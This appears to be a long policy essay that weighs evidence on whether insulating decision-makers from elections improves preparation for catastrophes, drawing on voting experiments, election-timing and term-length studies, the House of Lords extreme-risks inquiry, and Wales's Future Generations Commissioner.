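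Voting also changed people's own choices, raising the share of cooperators from 68 to 88 percent, probably because people who were willing to hold back no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them. But the vote worked only when it bound everyone. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84 percent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five members, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three and let the other two take what they liked.

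The failure of the partial vote suggests that voting helped by limiting everyone's share. An appointed official with the power to do that would also end the free-for-all that Hauser and colleagues compared voting with. Their results are strong evidence for binding collective decisions, but they do not show that elected decision-makers do better than insulated ones.

The main finding held up in a later experiment, although Hauser helped to run that one too. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, lowered the safe limit to 40 units and told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. This is closer to climate change, where nobody knows exactly how much warming would cause irreversible damage. In the experiment, 415 people made decisions. Groups without a vote renewed the pool 17 percent of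 the time when they knew the limit and 23 percent when they did not. Groups with a vote renewed it 88 and 85 percent of the time, respectively.

Balmford and colleagues also simulated applying the median rule, with a known limit, to choices that people had made without a vote. This raised the renewal rate only from 19 to 33 percent, whereas the rate with real voting was 90 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing more generously when they knew there would be a vote.

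### What the games leave out

The largest possible bonus in both experiments was about a dollar, so holding back in the original game cost each person around 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people behave much the same in similar laboratory games with stakes about ten times higher. That is reassuring, but ten dollars is still far less than a lasting tax rise. The participants were also unusually well informed, because the analysis includes only the roughly half of recruits who passed both quizzes on the rules.

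Neither game contains a rare catastrophe. A group that takes too much is certain to ruin the next group, and everybody knows this in advance. To represent a risk like a pandemic, a game would need pools that usually survive neglect but occasionally collapse, and players would see only whether a collapse had happened so far. Voters might then learn the wrong lesson from good luck, as Benoît and Dubra predict. Hauser and colleagues expect uncertainty and inequality to reduce cooperation.

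Participants also voted directly on a single question, without parties, campaigns or lobbyists. In real democracies, voters mostly choose representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Milinski and colleagues as evidence that elected representatives can make cooperation worse. This evidence supports insulation more than anything in the voting games does, because it suggests that representatives who need a group's votes can fail to act on the group's concern for the future.

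Another option is to let the group keep its power to decide but have some participants speak for future generations, as Kamijo and colleagues (2017) did. Their work belongs to Future Design, a Japanese research programme on how to bring future people's interests into present decisions. Balmford and colleagues list it among experiments in which new institutions generally led people to use shared resources more sustainably. Such a participant is more like a watchdog than an agency, but has the advantage of taking part in the discussion, whereas a commissioner who publishes a report has no guarantee that ministers will read it.

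### Experiments on politicians

Politicians may also be less short-sighted than the theory assumes. Ogami reviews an experiment in which Sheffer and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that an approaching election made Canadian local politicians less willing to invest in infrastructure. The politicians' beliefs about what voters wanted mattered more. If politicians underestimate voters' patience, giving them accurate information about public opinion could help while leaving all decisions with elected politicians.

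Cronert and Nyman (2023) found that Swedish local politicians supported long-term investments less when they required tax rises or spending cuts than when they were funded from a budget surplus. Yet even in scenarios with a close election, many preferred raising investment's share of spending to lowering it.

Mullin and Hansen (2023) told local politicians in the United States about news coverage of infrastructure failures. This increased support for charging residents more to pay for long-term improvements, but only among politicians who had faced an opponent in their last election. Electoral competition, which appointed officials don't face, seems to have made these politicians more responsive to the news, much as Maskin and Tirole's model predicts when voters can find out about bad decisions in time. But roads and water pipes fail often enough for local newspapers to report on them, while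 a country may go decades without a severe pandemic.

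## Statistical studies of election timing, term length and disaster policy

Researchers can also study electoral pressure in real politics, where careers are at stake rather than a small payment. Politicians who face more pressure usually differ from the rest in other ways, so the best studies use cases where chance timing or a lottery decided who had to worry about the next election.

Three claims in this research are easy to confuse: that elections shorten politicians' horizons, that insulating officials from elections lengthens them, and that policy on catastrophes improves as a result. A minister might let flood defences decay because an election is near, but an appointed official in the same post might also neglect them, out of indifference. A more far-sighted official might spend heavily and still build the wrong defences.

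### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal spending on natural disasters with the vote for the president's party in five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as compensation for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted what each county received in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the influence of permanent features, such as a location on a hurricane coast. They also controlled for national swings and the county's previous vote.

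When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Federal spending fits these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Political loyalty also seems to have affected relief, since a county received about 1.8 percent more for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern, as one would expect if politicians did not think it would win votes.

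Yet preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra $6.7 million this required saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Defences such as flood walls also reduce damage in later cycles. If the interest rate is 4 percent and defences lose 6 percent of their value each year, the total saving is about $15 per dollar.

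These figures are rough. The standard error of the damage estimate implies a 95 percent range of about $1.60 to $13 around the $7.37, though even the bottom of that range covers the cost within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra also point out that they measured the average value of past projects, and the next one would be worth less if governments had already picked the most urgent.

Impatience does not seem to explain the voters' behaviour. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when the same president had started and finished them. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would also reward preparedness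 spending paid to individuals, because only 0.4 percent of it took that form. The preference for personal payments may help explain why voters do not reward prevention at the polls, although most Americans favour it in surveys.

A large disaster can change that for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but not enough to explain the drop.

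Publicity may also help incumbents win votes for disaster planning. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan for disasters with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

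All this gives presidents a clear motive to neglect preparedness, but it is weaker evidence that elections cause the neglect. Every administration in the data belonged to a party that wanted to win the next election, so the county data cannot show how much an insulated agency would have spent. The hazards were also fairly ordinary. In 95 percent of cases, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 of damage in the three years before the election. If voters overlook preparation for such familiar dangers, they seem unlikely to reward it for much rarer ones.

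### Politicians with an election approaching

US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so in any vote some senators are close to an election while others are years away. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms*, used these staggered terms to study 29 votes in Congress on trade liberalisation between 1973 and 2005. Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 10 percentage points less likely to support liberalisation than other senators. They voted much like members of the House of Representatives, who are elected every two years.

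Senators who face elections in different years also won their seats in different political climates, which could explain some of the gap. Conconi and colleagues therefore followed individual senators through their terms and found the same pattern. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted for trade bills four times in the first four years of her first Senate term and against them twice in the last two years.

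Approaching elections had no detectable effect on senators who were retiring or who had won their seats by more than 60 percentage points. This is the most useful result for the case for insulation, because these senators had little to fear from voters. But the test is not very strong, because these safe seats make up only 4.9 percent of the observations, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and senators who choose to retire may be unusual in other ways.

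It is also unclear whether the trade votes were about the long term. Most economists expect freer trade to benefit a country overall, but some workers and firms lose from it, and a senator may side with them without discounting the future. Even senators from states with large export industries, where most voters should have gained, became more protectionist before elections. That looks like pandering in Maskin and Tirole's sense, and how harmful pandering is depends on what voters want.

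Voters sometimes want more environmental protection than politicians would otherwise provide. Ogami describes a study by McAlexander and Urpelainen (2020), who found that members of the House were more likely to support environmental bills before an election. Members with large contributions from the oil and gas industry tended to oppose such bills at other times but moved towards the public's position as the election approached, so shielding them from voters would presumably have helped their donors.

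Other environmental studies in Ogami's review suggest the opposite. Fankhauser and colleagues (2015) found that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, although they pass more on average than non-democracies. Stef and Ashta (2023) found a similar dip in new environmental rules across 125 countries in the year before legislative elections. But Garmann (2014) found no clear effect of election years on carbon dioxide emissions in rich countries. These findings are compatible, because delaying a climate law by a year until after an election hardly changes emissions if the law then passes and lasts.

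Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín (2021) examined how national leaders responded to the first wave of Covid-19. They compared leaders by how soon the next election was due when the outbreak began and by whether a term limit barred them from running again, neither of which the virus could have influenced. They measured policy with an Oxford index that runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (the strictest), averaged from each country's first case to 29 May 2020.

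In an interview with Méndez Beck, in *COVID-19 Governance Series*, Pulejo and Querubín said that leaders closer to an election imposed weaker restrictions, but only if they could run again. Most of the difference came from measures that hurt the economy, such as closing workplaces. Their preferred estimate is a reduction of 17 points. They compare it to the gap between Colombia, where the president could not run again and restrictions averaged 76.5, and France, where the president could run again and restrictions averaged 58.7. The comparison illustrates only the size of the reduction, because both countries were due to elect a president in spring 2022.

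Countries with term limits differ from countries without them, but those differences would not easily explain why the election date mattered in only one group, so the design is fairly convincing. It is less clear how widely the pattern holds. *Elections and Policies* (2023), which covers countries that held elections in the first year of the pandemic, also found that governments relaxed restrictions as the vote approached, but poorer, less democratic and less trusting countries accounted for the change. In the regions of Italy and Spain, incumbents who could run again were more likely to tighten restrictions than those who faced a term limit, perhaps because voters there wanted stricter rules.

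In Georgia, the government was reluctant to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of October 2020, according to *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia*. By one estimate, the election led to at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths. But some of that harm may have come from rallies and other campaigning, and an independent health agency could have prevented that part only by restricting the campaign.

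Pulejo and Querubín suggest giving supranational institutions a stronger mandate, so that some decisions no longer depend on leaders' electoral worries. Their results support the idea that elections influence emergency policy, but they compared elected leaders with one another and had no data on how a supranational body would have behaved. A high score on the index means strict rules, which may not have been the right ones. The benefits of a lockdown also arrive within weeks, so a leader who weakens one before an election is putting votes ahead of health. That is a different failing from neglecting a vaccine stockpile that nobody may need for thirty years.

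### Terms drawn by lot

The cleanest evidence on time horizons comes from a few legislatures that have assigned their members' term lengths by lottery. Titiunik (2015), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied three of them, the state senates of Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. After redistricting, every seat in these senates comes up for election at once. To return to staggered elections, the states then randomly assign two-year terms to some seats and four-year terms to the rest.

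Random assignment provides strong evidence because nothing about the senators influences who gets the longer term. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in ambition, ability, wealth and party, and in unmeasured qualities. They also vote on the same bills and live through the same events. If their behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, term length must be the reason.

Texas provided an unusual check on this reasoning, because its senate began work in January 1993 but did not draw lots for two-year and four-year terms until 25 March. Before the draw, the senators who would later receive two-year terms abstained in 2.1 percent of votes and the others in 2.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the draw, the two-year group abstained in 4.5 percent of votes and the four-year group in 2.7 percent.

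The table gives Titiunik's averages for each senate.

| Senate and session | Abstentions, two-year terms | Abstentions, four-year terms | Bills introduced, two-year terms | Bills introduced, four-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003–04 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

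The differences in abstentions in Texas and in bills in Arkansas are statistically significant, and the 2003 difference in Texas bills is nearly significant. The other differences could easily be due to chance. With only 31 senators in Texas, 35 in Arkansas and 59 in Illinois, the study could detect only fairly large effects. The Illinois result also needs an extra assumption, because the state assigned terms to three groups of districts rather than to each seat separately.

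Titiunik compared senators' voting records with the political leanings of their districts and found that senators with two-year terms matched their districts no more closely than those with four-year terms. These measures are crude, but they do not support the usual argument that frequent elections keep politicians responsive.

Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) found a more consistent effect in Argentina, as J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina* describes. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once, and a lottery in January 1984 assigned half of them two-year terms and half four-year terms. In 2001, another lottery gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years. Dal Bó and Rossi tracked the legislators' work over the next two years and combined several measures into an index of effort. Legislators with longer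 terms scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the lower house and 0.46 higher in the senate. In the lower house, they attended about 57 percent of committee meetings, compared with 51 percent for those with shorter terms, and won approval for nearly twice as many bills.

Dal Bó and Rossi doubt that campaigning explains why members with short terms worked less. Senators with six-year terms worked harder than those with four-year terms even in the first two years, when neither group had a campaign to run. In the lower house, the gap between members with longer and shorter terms did not widen in the second year, when the two-year members would have been campaigning. Longer terms also had a larger effect on members in competitive seats, who could not count on re-election to give them more time. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that politicians work harder when they expect to still be in office when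 the rewards come.

The evidence from the United States fits this explanation only partly. In Texas and Arkansas, the legislature meets in the first few months after an election, long before most of the next campaign, so fundraising cannot easily explain the differences. But a longer horizon alone does not explain why Illinois senators did not respond to longer terms as well. Titiunik suggests the reason is that Illinois has a full-time legislature and more staff, which leaves senators time for both lawmaking and campaigning. More resources might therefore have some of the same effects as a longer term.

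For long-horizon risks, the outcomes these studies measured are a more serious limitation than their sample sizes. A senator who introduces thirty bills may be thinking no further ahead than one who introduces twenty, and neither study measured whether the bills concerned the distant future. Two extra years also make little difference to a politician's chance of facing a rare disaster in office. Titiunik warns that lengthening every legislator's term could have different effects from lengthening the terms of only half, because legislators bargain with one another.

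A longer term also differs from insulation, because everyone in these lotteries could still seek re-election. The hope of re-election may partly explain why those with longer terms put the extra years to use. In US state legislatures with term limits, members who can no longer run again sponsor fewer bills. Postponing the next election and removing it may therefore have opposite effects on effort.

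### Countries with different electoral rules

No country assigns its electoral system by lottery, so researchers have to compare countries to study the effects of whole systems. Proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, and usually leads to coalition or minority governments. Ogami reports an argument by Lindvall (2017) that this sharing of power makes costly investments safer for the parties that propose them. A party in office can expect to keep some influence after the next election, so it has less reason to fear that its successors will cancel the benefits after its supporters have paid for them.

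In studies of high-income democracies, Finnegan found higher petrol taxes (2023) and more investment in climate policy (2022) where electoral competition was weaker and governments were therefore more secure. He also found more climate investment where governments routinely bargain with unions and business groups, because they can use the bargaining to compensate those who would lose from the policy.

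Both arguments are plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than a lottery would provide. Sweden and Britain differ not only in their electoral rules but also in union strength, tax levels and habits of political compromise. With only a few dozen rich democracies to compare, researchers can't hold all of these constant. Countries also rarely change their electoral systems, so there are few chances to compare a country with itself before and after, as Healy and Malhotra did with counties. The causation may even run backwards, if societies already good at compromise were more likely to adopt proportional representation.

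Evidence from within one country avoids some of these problems. Cronert and colleagues (2023), also in Ogami's review, found that Swedish local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning votes when they felt safe from defeat, and when they thought later governments were unlikely to reverse the policy. The study measured politicians' perceptions rather than their budgets, but its findings match Lindvall and Finnegan's reasoning. But competition does not discourage every kind of investment. Jacques (2022) found that parties in rich countries give education investment the most space in their manifestos when elections are most competitive.

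If safe politicians do invest more, that is some support for the claim that insulation lengthens horizons, although these politicians still have to face voters eventually. Lindvall's argument supports a different reform: giving more parties a lasting share of power, so that each has a reason to protect the others' investments. Under this reform, voters can still remove the people who make the decisions.

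These studies are unlikely to show which institutions prevent rare catastrophes. If thirty democracies each had a 1 percent yearly chance of some disaster, about three would suffer it in a decade, far too few to separate the effect of electoral rules from luck. Researchers have to compare policies instead, such as petrol taxes or flood-control spending, and rely on other evidence that those policies reduce the danger.

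## The House of Lords and other upper houses

Catastrophes are too rare for statistical study, but we can still examine closely how one insulated body deals with the risk. In December 2021 a committee of the unelected House of Lords published a long report on how the UK prepares for extreme risks. The government replied in writing to all 30 recommendations, so we can trace what the committee noticed, what it asked for and what it got.

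### How peers use their independence

Prime ministers nominate most peers, who keep their seats for life. There were 742 life peers in January 2026, according to Ballinger's *Written Evidence (RAP0014)*. Lord Trefgarne, a hereditary peer, retired in March 2026 after 63 years and 8 months, according to the House of Lords Library, having served under 15 prime ministers. He left just before hereditary peers lost their last seats. Of the 85 hereditary peers sitting on 10 March 2026, 29 received life peerages.

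Peers use their power to amend bills far more often than their power to delay them. They can insist on an amendment until the Commons accepts it or the government stops seeking their agreement. If the Commons passes the same bill again in the next session, at least a year after first approving it in principle, the bill can become law without the Lords' consent.

In autumn 2021, for example, the Duke of Wellington, a peer with no party, persuaded the Lords to vote for a duty on water companies to take all reasonable steps to keep untreated sewage out of rivers. MPs rejected it, many of their constituents complained, and within a week the government promised a duty of its own. The peers had raised the issue, but pressure from voters did much to change the policy.

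Inquiries are more relevant to dangers that no bill yet addresses. Horne (2026), who has advised committees in both Houses, thinks the Lords scrutinises policy better. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, Horne says that MPs are overloaded with constituency problems, that party pressures interrupt their work, and that some Commons committee chairs chase publicity. The theory of electoral short-termism would predict this, but it is one insider's judgement, made as part of an argument against wholesale reform of the Lords.

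Secure seats also allow members to do very little. Barber, in *Written Evidence RAP0006*, reports that 966 peers were eligible to attend during the parliament that ended in 2024. Of these, 28 never came and another 127 attended on fewer than a tenth of sitting days. A Lords committee has proposed removing peers who attend less than 20 percent of the time, averaged over two sessions, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026).

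The same committee's phased retirement age, discussed in the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Retirement and Participation Committee's Report* (2026), would have a much larger effect. Figures from UK Parliament imply that it would remove 147 current members in its first year and 353 by July 2034.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has wanted to go much further. Mahmood (2026), in *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*, reported plans to shrink the House and replace it with a senate representing the regions. If voters elected that senate, the UK would no longer have an insulated upper house. Some peers would welcome the change, including the youngest, Carmen Smith, whom Mortimer (2026) interviewed in *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire*. Smith is promoting a bill to abolish the House, partly because membership is a job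 for life. She is 30, so even with retirement at 80 she could sit for another fifty years.

### An inquiry into extreme risks

The main evidence on how peers approach catastrophic risk is *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. The committee's 12 members heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021, and received 99 written submissions. They took evidence on biosecurity, artificial intelligence, nuclear power and ageing infrastructure, and studied what a severe solar storm could do to electricity grids and satellites.

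In June 2021 the government let members read the Official-Sensitive version of the National Security Risk Assessment, though not the more highly classified Secret version. They could not discuss its contents in print, but they used it to check their conclusions and spoke privately with two successive ministers about possible changes. Although their seats were secure, they still needed the government's permission to see the document.

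Seven of the twelve members had been ministers and five had been MPs. The others included an engineer, a business executive and the astronomer Martin Rees, a founder of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members no longer needed votes, but they also had experience that few serving MPs could match, so it is hard to tell what insulation contributed. A Commons committee with the same knowledge might have reached the same conclusions. Reforms may also reduce this expertise. One member, Viscount Thurso, was among the hereditary peers who lost their seats in April 2026 without receiving a life peerage, and Rees will be 87 when the proposed retirement age would take effect.

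The committee complained most strongly about secrecy. Officials compiled the assessment largely among themselves and consulted outsiders case by case. Nine expert groups examined some of the risks, but it was hard to find out who belonged to them. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies, was supposed to check parts of the assessment, but some members lacked the security clearance to read all the relevant material. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the process, told the committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". The committee concluded that much of the assessment could safely be public, and it is more convincing on this point than on most others because its members had read the secret document.

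The peers relied on testimony about short-termism. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, wrote that "no government is incentivised to prepare" for major risks that are unlikely to materialise during its term. They added that the public might see precautions as a waste if the disaster never came. Toby Harris, a peer who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, wondered whether democracies could take a long view when politicians think "not in my term of office". The committee did not test these expert opinions, but they are consistent with Healy and Malhotra's evidence that American voters reward relief and ignore preparedness.

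Witnesses who had worked at the top of government also blamed the Treasury. Margaret Beckett, a former foreign secretary, said that in her experience the hardest thing was getting it to consider long-term implications instead of this year's budget or the next. Peter Ricketts, a former national security adviser, thought other departments had learned the same habit, investing in what was already happening and seldom in what might happen. The committee itself complained that the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, discounts future benefits at rates that favour short-term gains.

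The complaint about discounting is only partly right. Suppose a £30 billion project would prevent the disaster in the earlier example, which has an expected loss of £3 billion a year, for fifty years. The expected saving is £150 billion, which is worth about £70 billion today at 3.5 percent a year, the Green Book's standard rate at the time. Discounting cuts the benefit by more than half, but the project is still worth over twice its cost. If governments reject projects like this, annual budgets and the appeal of more visible spending are more likely reasons than the discount rate.

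The committee's main proposal was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. As a watchdog, the Office would set standards, audit the government's preparations and commission research, but it could not spend money on precautions or order departments to take them. The peers also wanted to constrain the government with a target for resilience spending, based on the capabilities the Office thought the country needed.

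Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, had told the committee that creating a resilience minister would not work, because no such minister would have the rank to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend more on "something that is not happening". He wanted an independent body with powers set out in statute. The committee asked for a "non-departmental body" but did not say that Parliament should establish it by law. Ministers can close some such bodies without asking Parliament, so this one might have been easy to abolish.

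### What the government accepted

The Cabinet Office published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 17 March 2022. Ministers accepted nine recommendations outright and agreed with "the principle" of eighteen. They left one, renaming the secretariat that runs the risk assessment, to a separate review. They rejected two: a legal duty on operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

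The table follows the recommendations that matter most for long-horizon risks.

| What the committee wanted | Government's answer, March 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of ministers to oversee threats and hazards | Accepted | A new subcommittee of the National Security Council already existed by the time of the reply |
| An independent Office and a Chief Risk Officer | "Further consideration" | A Head of Resilience inside the Cabinet Office, but no independent Office by July 2025 |
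| A spending target for resilience | Agreed in principle, to explore further | No target of the kind proposed; in June 2025 the UK joined a NATO pledge to spend up to 1.5 percent of GDP on a broad category that includes civil preparedness |
| Publication of the Official-Sensitive assessment unless national security forbids it | Agreed to share as much as possible | A much fuller public register in August 2023 |
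| A five-year horizon for all risks, and fifteen years for slow, unlikely or very serious ones | Up to five years where appropriate, with slow-building risks handled separately | A separate analysis of slow-building risks in July 2025 |
| A renewed biological security strategy | Accepted, with publication promised in 2022 | Publication in June 2023 |
| A yearly debate in Parliament on the risk assessment | Accepted | An annual ministerial statement on risk, first given in December 2023 |

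Ministers accepted nine recommendations outright, none of which gave an independent body any power over the government. They agreed to train staff, work with other countries, revise guidance and fund local emergency planning at £7.5 million a year for three years. They gave weaker answers to proposals that would have exposed them to an independent auditor or committed them to a level of spending. Acceptance could also commit the government to very little, as when the Cabinet Office agreed only to consider running a residential course for future leaders, which was all the committee had asked.

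Even where the government acted, the peers were not the only cause. The Cabinet Office said it had already identified many of the same improvements through its own reviews and a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. Covid-19 would have created pressure for reform anyway. The peers probably had most influence on the risk assessment, because officials consulted them while revising its method. The government then agreed to use several scenarios for some risks and to look further ahead. But the Royal Academy of Engineering was advising on the same revision, so it is unclear which changes the peers caused.

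The members' long tenure also did little to help them follow up, because Lords committees appointed for a single inquiry normally disband once they report. The House can revisit their recommendations later, but the members who know most about the subject no longer have their own staff or hearings. The idea of an independent office returned in July 2024, when the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended a statutory body with a similar purpose.

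### How far the inquiry supports insulation

Peers could have examined the whole system before a disaster, but the House appointed this committee on 15 October 2020, almost seven months after the UK's first lockdown began. The government had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks for a decade. Other Lords committees had examined pandemics earlier, though this inquiry was broader. Peers can ignore the next election, but disasters still draw their attention, much as Hurricane Katrina drew that of California's voters, who approved billions for flood control the following year.

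The committee recommended general resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from many kinds of shock, rather than preparation only for a repeat of the last disaster. It also gave several pages to solar storms, although the largest on record, the Carrington Event, happened in 1859. Elected politicians would gain little from raising that subject, so its inclusion is perhaps the best sign in the inquiry of a longer horizon. But one would expect a committee that included Martin Rees to raise it whether or not he had to face voters.

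The committee's recommendations are harder to reconcile with the case for insulation. Its members thought elected politicians were too little involved in assessing risks. Officials in each department wrote the assessments, other officials combined them, and ministers approved the result near the end. Hargreaves called the process "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". The ministerial subcommittee responsible for approval stopped meeting in July 2019 and was not meeting when the pandemic began. The committee wanted it restored, along with training for ministers and more scrutiny by Parliament.

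Career officials ran the assessment with little interference from politicians, yet the peers found it secretive, weak on slow-building dangers and biased against unlikely disasters. The Treasury's permanent staff do not face elections either, although the chancellor does. Neither group had taken a long view, despite being insulated from voters.

A supporter of insulation could answer that civil servants are only partly insulated, because they work for ministers and share their wish to avoid embarrassment. The committee thought fear of criticism encouraged secrecy. Its proposals would have given ministers and independent experts different jobs. Ricketts argued that officials should assess the risks first, but that "in the end ministers have to own the risk prioritisation". The new Office would then have checked whether the preparations were adequate. This is close to Maskin and Tirole's idea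 of independent evaluators who help voters judge politicians. The committee's plan supports creating a watchdog, but offers little reason to move the decisions themselves to an agency.

### Upper houses in France, Canada and the United States

Comparing the Lords with upper houses in other countries could help separate the effect of long tenure from the effects of the chamber's other peculiarities, but the evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. The chambers also differ in how they choose members and how much power they have, so the effect of tenure is hard to isolate. Reports that turned out to be right are also easier to find than dangers that a chamber missed.

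| Chamber | Who chooses the members | How long they serve | Power over ordinary bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Mostly the prime minister | Life | Can delay for about a year |
| French Senate | Mainly local councillors | Six years, with half the seats up every three years | Can delay, but the government can give the other chamber the final say |
| Canadian Senate | Prime minister, with advice from an independent board since 2016 | Until age 75 | Can block, but rarely does |
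| US Senate | Voters in each state | Six years, with a third of the seats up every two years | Can block |

The French Senate has had a permanent delegation for foresight since 2009. Its members choose long-term subjects and publish reports, but cannot bind the government. In July 2012, when most politicians had lost interest in the 2009 flu pandemic, one member, Fabienne Keller, wrote a report for the delegation on the threat from new infectious diseases. The warning did not lead to lasting action, and the French state let its stockpile of masks shrink from more than a billion in 2009 to well under 200 million by early 2020.

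Directly elected French politicians have done similar work. In 1990 Christian Bataille, a member of the National Assembly, reported on radioactive waste for a technology assessment office that both chambers share. A 1991 law set up fifteen years of research into disposing of the most dangerous waste. Bataille had to win elections throughout his career, so his long-term work probably owed more to a dedicated office and a clear subject than to protection from voters.

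The Canadian Senate resembles the Lords more closely, and its best-known work on pandemics also came after an outbreak. SARS killed 44 people in Canada in 2003. That November a Senate committee chaired by Michael Kirby recommended a new national public health agency, and the government created one in 2004. This was a quicker and fuller response than the Lords committee received. But a government-appointed expert panel had recommended such an agency a month earlier, so it might well have been created without the Senate report.

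US senators serve long terms but still face election, so the Senate can be used to study the effect of long terms separately from that of insulation. Senators seem freer to take unpopular positions early in their terms, as Conconi and colleagues found in votes on trade. On climate change, however, the House of Representatives, whose members serve shorter terms, passed a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, and the Senate never voted on it.

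Senate rules explain the chamber's record on climate legislation better than senators' time horizons do. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate, and states that produce coal and oil have as many senators as states with far more people. In 2022 the Senate passed large subsidies for clean energy through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. The vice president had to break a 50–50 tie, so the same senators, serving the same terms, would not have passed the bill under the ordinary rules.

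## Wales's Future Generations Commissioner

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives 56 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, councils, health boards and fire services, a specific duty to protect future generations. None of the upper houses discussed above has such a duty. The commissioner monitors how well the Welsh bodies perform it. The commissioner has much less power than the House of Lords but a much clearer mandate, so Wales helps to show how much a watchdog can achieve with a clear mandate and little power.

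### What the Act requires

Each body must set its own well-being objectives, design them to contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals concern prosperity, resilience, health, equality, community cohesion, culture and the Welsh language, and Wales's responsibilities to the rest of the world.

The bodies must also try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Act lists five "ways of working" for doing this. The table applies them to a hypothetical council deciding how to protect a town from flooding.

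| Way of working | What it means | What the council might do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Balance present needs against later ones | Plan for the river levels expected in 2080 |
| Prevention | Act before problems arise or get worse | Restore wetlands upstream |
| Integration | Consider the effects on other goals and other bodies | Check whether a flood wall would damage a habitat |
| Collaboration | Work with other organisations | Share the plan with the health board and the environmental regulator |
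| Involvement | Include the people affected | Consult residents and farmers |

These duties mostly concern how a body reaches its decisions. In evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, the Cardiff University academic Caer Smyth explained that courts could probably enforce some of the duties, but only as matters of procedure. A council that carefully considered the risk of flooding in 2080 and then built the cheapest wall might well have complied. The Act therefore constrains public bodies much less tightly than a numerical target would.

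Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker will serve until 2030. The commissioner monitors and advises public bodies and carries out research. The deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told the Senedd committee that Wales has three kinds of commissioner. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, protect the rights of a particular group. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, who encourages and advises. Walker called this the weakest of the three kinds.

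The office spends much of its time giving advice. Its staff handle about 800 requests for help a year, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025). This advice may improve many small decisions, but it also means the commissioner has to criticise organisations whose cooperation the office needs.

### A section 20 review from opening to response

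The commissioner's strongest power is the section 20 review. The commissioner can use it to examine whether a public body set its objectives properly, what it has done to meet them and how far it has succeeded. The body can withhold information only if another law forbids its release. The commissioner must take account of any examination by the Auditor General for Wales, who audits the same bodies.

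Howe carried out the first two reviews. The first examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year on building projects, goods and services. According to Wales247, she concluded that the bodies often did not spend this money in the interests of future generations, and that the Welsh Government was failing to give clear leadership.

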